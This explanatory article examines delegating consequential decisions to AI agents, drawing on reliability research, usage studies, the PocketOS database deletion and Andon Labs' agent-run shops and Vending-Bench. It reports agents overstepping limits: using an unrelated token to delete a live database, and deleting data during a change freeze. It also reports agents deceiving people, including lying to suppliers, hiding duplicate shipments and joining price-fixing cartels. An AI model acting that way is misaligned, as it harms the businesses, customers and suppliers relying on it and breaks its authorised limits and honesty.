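# Delegating consequential decisions to AI agents in firms, infrastructure, finance, government and research

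## What delegation to an AI agent involves, and why higher stakes change it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. For example, an agent with access to a shop's accounts can send a customer a refund, rather than just draft a letter about it as a chatbot would. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) with ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions and feeds the results back to it. Agents first became widely used in programming, where mistakes tend to be found quickly and are usually easy to undo. Companies, governments and laboratories are now trying or proposing them for running businesses, controlling industrial plant, moving money, deciding public claims and doing research, where mistakes can do far more damage and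 some are impossible to undo.

Delegation means handing a task to someone or something else, together with the authority to act and an allocation of responsibility for the result. This definition follows *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind that distinguishes delegating a task from merely splitting it up. Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle returns. If one model reads the customer's email, another looks up the order and a third writes the reply, the retailer has only split the task. It delegates once it has settled how large a refund the agent may pay and from which account, who watches the payments, and who answers to the customer when one goes wrong. When a task is short, predictable and low in stakes, arranging and checking the delegation can take more effort than the task is worth.

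Authority is what an agent is permitted to do, which can differ greatly from what it is able to do. If the retailer's written instructions forbid refunds above $200 but the agent holds a password that opens the whole account, the agent can empty the account without having the authority to. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires. Tomašev and colleagues extend this rule to agents that delegate to other agents. An agent that passes on part of its work should grant only the access that part requires, which might be permission to read certain rows of a database without changing anything.

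### Criticality, reversibility, verifiability and opacity

How much authority is safe to delegate depends on the agent and on the task's criticality and reversibility. Criticality is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong. Reversibility is how far someone can undo an action's effects, and how difficult or expensive that is. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is easy to undo, unlike sending the email, deleting the database or executing a financial trade. Irreversible actions are often not the most harmful ones. A typing error in a press release can't be undone but does no harm, whereas an accidental factory shutdown loses a day's output even though the factory can be restarted.

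Verifiability is how easily someone can check a result. A computer can check a mathematical proof in a formal language line by line, while open-ended research is among the hardest work to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when work is too hard to check, the delegator should keep splitting it until each piece matches an existing check, such as an automatic test of a few lines of code. This rule suits work that divides into independent pieces. In other work, checking each piece can miss a problem with the whole. For example, every one of the retailer's refunds could pass its check while the returns policy as a whole loses money.

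Opacity is the extent to which people cannot tell why a system acted as it did or predict what it will do. The delegator often sees only an agent's inputs and outputs, particularly when another company owns the model. Access to the agent's written reasoning helps, but that reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. A supervisor looking at a failure may therefore be unable to tell incompetence from malice. How much this matters depends on the other properties. Few people need to know why a model wrote a piece of code a certain way if tests can check it and an engineer can withdraw it in a minute. But when the result of a decision will not be known for two years, a supervisor must judge it until then mostly by the reasons for it.

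Under the DeepMind proposal, these properties should also govern permissions. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would receive access only for the current task and its duration, with a person's approval where appropriate. After a failure, the system can automatically reassign a reversible task, but it should stop the work or bring in a human if the task is irreversible and highly critical.

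### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or directing each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that it doesn't simply rise with capability. The paper describes five versions of a hypothetical agent that differ only in the user's role. Each version has the same model, tools and computer, and gets the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

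| Level | User's role | Who does what | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports the user has opened |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any time | The agent reads the reports, the user analyses the data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works; the user gives direction and feedback | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
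| 4 | Approver | The user steps in only to clear an obstacle or sign off an action | The agent picks the datasets, then asks for a login and a yes to its chosen format |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report without asking anything |

Feng and colleagues accept that an agent's capability influences how much autonomy to give it, but capability doesn't settle the choice. A strong agent can be required to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if its task is narrow enough. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has a great deal of autonomy but can do very little.

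Delegating consequential decisions gets difficult at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, a person must approve certain actions before they take effect. The agent may fail to recognise that an action is consequential and never ask for approval, or the person may start approving requests without reading them after a long run of sensible ones. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn revenue on its own poses similar risks to one that needs a simple click of approval to do so. At level 5, the agent needs no approval and the user has only an off-switch, which helps if someone notices the trouble before the damage is complete. Feng and colleagues think level 5 could be appropriate inside a sealed test environment, and possibly for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. None of the levels specifies how many agents one person can supervise.

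How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how much autonomy it has. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that coding assistants spread widely despite patchy reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful to that programmer, but if it ran alone, nobody would be there to notice the failures.

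### How errors build up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still fail often on long tasks. Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would therefore succeed at a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 95% of the time (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

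*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete with a given probability of success s, which is ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, an agent can complete about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test makes the feasible task about ten times longer. But a 50% chance is too low for a task like moving money. To finish 50 steps with 99% probability, an agent must make an error on no more than about one step in 5,000.

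Real agents break the formula's assumptions, and sometimes do worse than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models tested on this task got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more new mistakes, including the larger models. For models that reason at length before answering, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since the strongest models now generally work that way, this failure probably matters less than it did in 2025.

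Assuming that an agent's repeated runs succeed or fail independently is a worse problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, compares agents by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. An average success rate near one half therefore describes a minority of the tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This consistency helps a delegator if someone can tell beforehand which tasks the agent can do. If not, running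 the agent again on a task it cannot do will mostly produce the same failure.

It also makes it hard to predict success at high reliability from success at moderate reliability. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work a task represents, which is similar to the assumption behind pⁿ. On that model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis persuaded him that the risk falls as a task proceeds. Zhao then showed that the success curve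 cannot establish this either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve. The disagreement matters in practice because two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

An agent's ability to notice and repair its errors affects its chance of finishing a long task more than anything else. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting harm, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.61 to 0.95. (This ignores the extra steps that repair takes.) Measured repair rates are lower. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 without help. The rate was 54.8% on computer tasks such as editing documents and 32.8% on web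 tasks. With the same 1% error rate, an agent that repairs 54.8% of its errors has about a 0.80 chance of finishing 50 steps. The models in these runs are a generation or more old, and newer models seem to repair more of their errors. On shared tasks where every model erred, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. A small model in *ReflectPO* (2026) recovered from fewer than one in five of its faulty steps.

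Agents usually repaired errors within two or three steps, though the slowest repair took 78. Among runs with at least one error, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they had repaired every error, 20.6% when they had repaired none and 18.0% when they had repaired only some. Partial repair therefore appears to help very little. The higher completion rate after full repair may partly reflect easier tasks having errors that are easier to fix.

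An agent can repair a mistake only if it can detect and undo it, so verifiability and reversibility matter here too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their reasoning with no outside check do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. A failing test or an error message gives the agent outside evidence of a mistake. To make mistakes reversible, *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved matching snapshots of an agent's working memory and the environment it was changing, so that the agent could return to an earlier point and try again knowing what had failed. This raised success rates, but the snapshots cover only an environment that the system controls, so restoring one would not reverse a payment already sent to someone else's bank.

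With enough checking, AI systems can complete very long chains of steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. Their system asked for each move separately, collected answers until one led every other answer by k votes, and completed the puzzle without an error. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers are all the same (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives roughly a one-in-three chance of a million perfect moves, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

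Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. On a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, *LEAD* (2026) found steps where models consistently favored the same wrong move, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. Agents fail some of METR's tasks every time, which suggests that ordinary work contains such steps too. Business decisions also rarely divide into a million moves with one correct answer each.

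### What a missed error costs

Suppose the retailer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which makes 10 errors. Checks catch 90% of errors, so one gets through each day, and it costs $50. In general:

expected daily loss = actions × error rate × share of errors missed × cost per error

Here that is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × $50, or $50 a day. The retailer should delegate if the agent saves it more than that.

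If the same agent, with the same checks, did work in which each missed error cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $5 million a day. To bring that back down to $50, the firm would have to make missed errors 100,000 times rarer, going from 1 in 10,000 actions to 1 in a billion, or one every 274 years at 10,000 actions a day. If it improved only the checks, they could miss no more than one error in a million, instead of one in ten. If it improved only the agent, the agent could make no more than one error in 100 million actions. If it improved both, it could aim for one error in a million actions and checks that miss one error in a thousand.

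Aviation does aim for numbers of this size. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, though this is measured in hours rather than actions. It also requires flight-critical software to behave the same way every time. AI agents are a long way from that. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Two years of new models brought only small gains in overall reliability. In simulated customer service, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often, and serious violations were rare.

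The formula is crude because it multiplies averages. Suppose nine of the retailer's ten daily errors cost $50 each and the checks catch them all, while the tenth costs $5,000 and they miss it. The average error costs $545, so the formula gives an expected loss of $545 a day, but the real loss is $5,000. A similar gap is likely wherever the expensive errors are also the hard ones to spot. An expected loss also leaves out how bad the worst day can be. Losing $50 every day averages the same as losing $5 million once in 274 years, but a firm with $1 million in the bank would survive only the daily losses. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since good behaviour 99% of the time would hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

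The cost per error may be the easiest of the formula's four numbers to change, because the firm can lower it by limiting the agent's authority, without improving the model. If the firm caps each payment at $500, and an error costs no more than the payment itself, the expected loss is at most $500 a day with the original agent and checks. If only five of the 10,000 daily actions could ever cost $5 million, the firm can have a person decide those five instead of the agent.

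## Software work: where delegation to agents has gone furthest

Programmers started using agents early, so software has the longest record of what people delegate, how they supervise the work and what goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

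### Why software came first

Programmers had ways to catch and undo their own mistakes long before agents existed. Suppose an agent is changing how a shop's website calculates sales tax. It edits a separate copy of the code under version control, software that records every change and can restore any earlier version. Automated tests then run the new code on orders whose correct tax the team already knows. If the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code, and someone on the team can read the altered lines before accepting ("merging") it. The team can also try the new version in a staging environment, a copy of the system that no customer uses. If a fault still reaches customers, the team restores the old version.

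All this makes code unusually easy to check and reverse. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, suggests similar reasons for software's lead: the work is digital, splits into modules and produces results that people can verify.

Some companies have built these protections into the agent itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives each of its cloud agents an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer) where it can run and test the program it has just written. Such agents create 30% of the pull requests that the company merges into its own code. Many pull requests from agents are never merged. In Cursor's data for June 2026, users merged 67% of the pull requests from the shortest conversations with a cloud agent, and 59% of those from the longest. Users may have dropped some of the rest for reasons other than quality,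 but unmerged changes don't harm customers, whatever the reason.

Version control protects only what is stored in it, usually code. It can't restore customer records in a live database or recall an email.

### What Anthropic measured

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people use agents comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from the interface through which other companies build on Claude. The sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could not reliably link one call to the next. The study also used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers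 from reading it themselves.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

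These figures still leave reason for concern. If a firm's agents took 10,000 actions a day, about 80 would be irreversible at the same rate. "Involved in some way" is a much looser standard than approving an action before it takes effect, and Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. When it checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. Involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably in part because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

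Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and a better product contributed along with more capable models. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

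Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to around 9%. Both can rise because interrupting partly replaces approving. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. With approvals off, they see the bad command only when the agent is already at work and have to interrupt to stop it.

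Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, but acknowledges that they may also bring harder tasks, which need more correcting. Even if users are watching closely, they may interrupt too late. The agent's own questions are another check. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to seek approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%.

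The study covers one provider and relies on a model's judgement to classify actions. It also examines most actions in isolation, so it can miss harmful sequences made up of harmless-looking steps. For example, reading a settings file and logging in to a server are both routine, but an agent that does one after the other may be using a password from the file that was meant for something else. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. Many of the riskiest, such as planting code to steal passwords, looked like security tests, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered took place. Because the sample consists of single actions, it overrepresents work that takes many small steps, such as programming, so software's share of the businesses using agents could be well below half.

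### Who decides what

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

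The count gives every decision equal weight. Choosing a command that wipes a disk and choosing a file name each count as one execution decision. A user can therefore set the goal and make every other planning decision, yet still leave the most dangerous choice of the session to the agent as it works out the details.

Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Instructions from users who showed expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software includes deploying it and configuring the systems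 it runs on, where version control often gives less protection. The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

People are handing over larger tasks to Codex, according to OpenAI's figures. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours of human work, and by May 2026 25.6% did. The figures count requests, whether or not Codex completed the work, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the estimates as directional. Within OpenAI, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026, while the heaviest 1% had recently been running 71 hours or more of agent work a day across several agents at once. Nobody can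 follow that much work in a day, so those employees must be relying on tests, summaries and finished results. In other organisations, about two-thirds of Codex users never had two agents running at the same time in the week studied.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking for permission by default on most of its subscription plans. A separate automatic check now blocks actions that it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action.

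In a study from outside the AI companies, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave an agent in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between the kinds of work explained only 2.1%. Autonomy in this sample thus depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work, whereas the DeepMind proposal would base an agent's permissions on the stakes and reversibility of the task.

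Developers who read an agent's code carefully were also not much more likely to read its requests carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without a close look more often than other developers did. Only 20% of all the developers surveyed logged or audited what their agents had done. The exact percentages deserve some caution because volunteers were describing their own habits and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions in screening.

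### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, an employee of its hosting provider, Railway, gave another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They disagree about blame but agree on which command deleted the database.

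The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a login problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. This required a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses, without realising that it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, and the volume turned out to hold the live data. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

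The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses piece together the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Several ordinary protections were missing or failed:

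| Protection | What it normally does | What happened at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials | A token opens only what its task requires | A token for managing web addresses could delete storage |
| Separate environments | Work in staging cannot touch the live system | The token worked on both |
| Confirmation | A person confirms a destructive action | Railway's programming interface asked for none |
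| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays recoverable for a time | The website allowed 48 hours to undo, the programming interface none |
| Separate backups | Copies survive the loss of the original | The backups PocketOS could see disappeared with the volume |

Delayed deletion was probably the most important of these, because it works even if nobody foresees the mistake. Railway already had it, but only for deletions people made on its website. The programming interface, which was meant for scripts, immediately carried out any request with a valid token. That is reasonable when an engineer has decided beforehand what the script will do, but here the agent made its own decision and used the channel with the fewest checks. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and now delays the deletion of backups too.

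Least privilege would also have helped, but it is hard to get right. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens restricted to one project or environment, but its process didn't make the choice obvious. Even a restricted token might not have protected PocketOS, because managing the web addresses of a live service presumably requires access to the live environment. The token would also have needed a limit on the kinds of action it allowed.

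The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing technical stopped it from breaking them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply, which the press called a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because the model produced it afterwards in answer to a question, although a wrong guess does fit the facts. Reviewing the agent's code would not have caught the deletion, because the deletion never appeared in any code.

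Similar accidents happened before and after. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a year later Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and destroyed a database that backups only partly restored. Newer models evidently still make this kind of mistake. Three incidents aren't enough to estimate how often it happens, though, because nobody has published how many agents hold similar access without causing harm.

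### What carries over to other sectors

Developers of agents have concentrated on software even more than users have. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing and comparing agents) containing 72,342 tasks. They had a model match a large sample of the tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations, and human checkers agreed with about 90% of the matches. Most of the benchmark effort went to computing and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management work, which is 88% digital, made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, made up 0.3%.

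Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to benchmark designers preferring tasks that are easy to specify and check. Progress on benchmarks is therefore mostly progress on work that was already the safest to delegate. The benchmarks include almost no tasks that depend on dealing with other people. Most fields outside computing, business and office work also had few or no tasks of more than about six steps, so the benchmarks barely measure longer work in those fields. Agents' success rates dropped sharply as tasks grew more complex, even in software, where they have had the most practice.

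In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29% of the time, close to the 34% for people in software jobs. A lawyer, for example, can evidently get a working program out of an agent. But this doesn't show that an agent could do the lawyer's own job, because the tests that check a program work equally well whoever asked for it, but can't check legal advice.

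The way programmers supervise agents may carry over to other fields better than the agents' success rates do. A manager or claims officer has the same reasons as a programmer to stop reading an agent's requests. Anthropic expects people in other fields to trust agents more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. OpenAI's experience suggests that this difficulty does not always slow adoption much. In its legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of AI output rose from roughly 20% to 75% within about a month in spring 2026. OpenAI is an unusual employer, with unlimited use and a company-wide push to adopt the tool. In other organisations, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's output. Still, OpenAI's lawyers adopted agents quickly without anything like a programmer's automated tests.

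Organizations outside software can adopt some of its protections, such as limited credentials and a delay before an action becomes final. A law firm could hold an agent's court filings for a day before submitting them, but it would still have no automatic test for whether a contract clause will survive a dispute five years later.

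## A small business run by an agent: Project Vend and what followed

Programmers can check code with automated tests, but a shopkeeper has to learn from weeks of sales whether a price was right, and by then may have promised it to dozens of customers. Project Vend was a very low-stakes trial of this kind of work, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

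### What the agent controlled

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It decided what to stock, when to reorder, what to charge and how to answer customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees writing to it on Slack. It was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

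People did the physical work and acted as intermediaries between the agent and the outside world. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, posed as the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. In the second phase Claudius could browse real suppliers' websites but couldn't pay them, so a person had to check every purchase. The agent therefore had wide authority over prices and customers but very little over spending.

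### How it lost money

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful substances, but it was much worse at setting prices. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it then sold at a loss. Human control over purchases did not prevent this, because Claudius could still set prices below cost.

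Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind, even though a six-pack costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Customers kept talking Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. If an item costs $8 and sells for $10, a 25% discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss on each sale. Anthropic suspects that the model gave in so easily because it was trained to be a helpful assistant.

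The strangest failure began on March 31, 2025, when Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or why it ended. A snack shop could stay open without an explanation, but a business with employees and real suppliers could tolerate much less of this behavior.

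### What improved the results

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful shop, with two machines in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. Anthropic had moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had also changed its instructions, tools and colleagues:

| Change | How it worked | Purpose or result |
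|---|---|---|
| Research before quoting | Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request | Prices rose and waits lengthened, but both became more realistic |
| Cost records | The inventory system always showed what each item had cost | Meant to prevent sales at a loss |
| Payment links | Claudius could collect the money before ordering | Meant to protect it from customers who didn't pay |
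| A merchandise agent, "Clothius" | It designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts | Many of its products made a decent profit |
| A chief executive agent, "Seymour Cash" | It set sales targets and ruled on financial requests | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

These changes overlapped, and customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes, and it catches a bad price before a customer hears it.

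The chief executive may have done more harm than good. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved roughly 89% of them. Refunds and store credits gave up the whole price of an item, where a discount would have given up only part. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic rewrote their instructions. The chief executive was a poor check on Claudius because both ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

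### Agents with shops and employees

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents much more authority. It opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco selling snacks, candles and books, and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. The founders signed the largest commitment, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, which was well beyond Luna's budget.

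SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring. The founders helped with the lease and permits. Luna hired two people but didn't tell them at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it got one of them to come in at the last minute. Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees their wages regardless of the agent's mistakes.

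By August, Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and that someone had to remind it. Enforcing a rule after forgetting it for weeks may well seem unfair to the dismissed worker, even when the lateness is clear. The shop also seems to be doing poorly as a business. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast, though the founders had said from the beginning that they didn't expect it to make much money.

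A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described strong sales two weeks after Mona took over, though these may have come from curiosity and don't show whether the café was profitable. Mona also bought badly. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quoted Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They could easily spot these mistakes but would not have seen a bad supply contract.

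### A simulated year of business

One shop can't show whether an agent was skilled or lucky, so Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs each model through the same simulated year several times. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

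In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's average, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A typical human shopkeeper might make far less.

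Some models made part of their money dishonestly. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

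Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete at the same location. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time, but it still lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. A firm that replaces one model with the next can't assume that its agent will behave as before.

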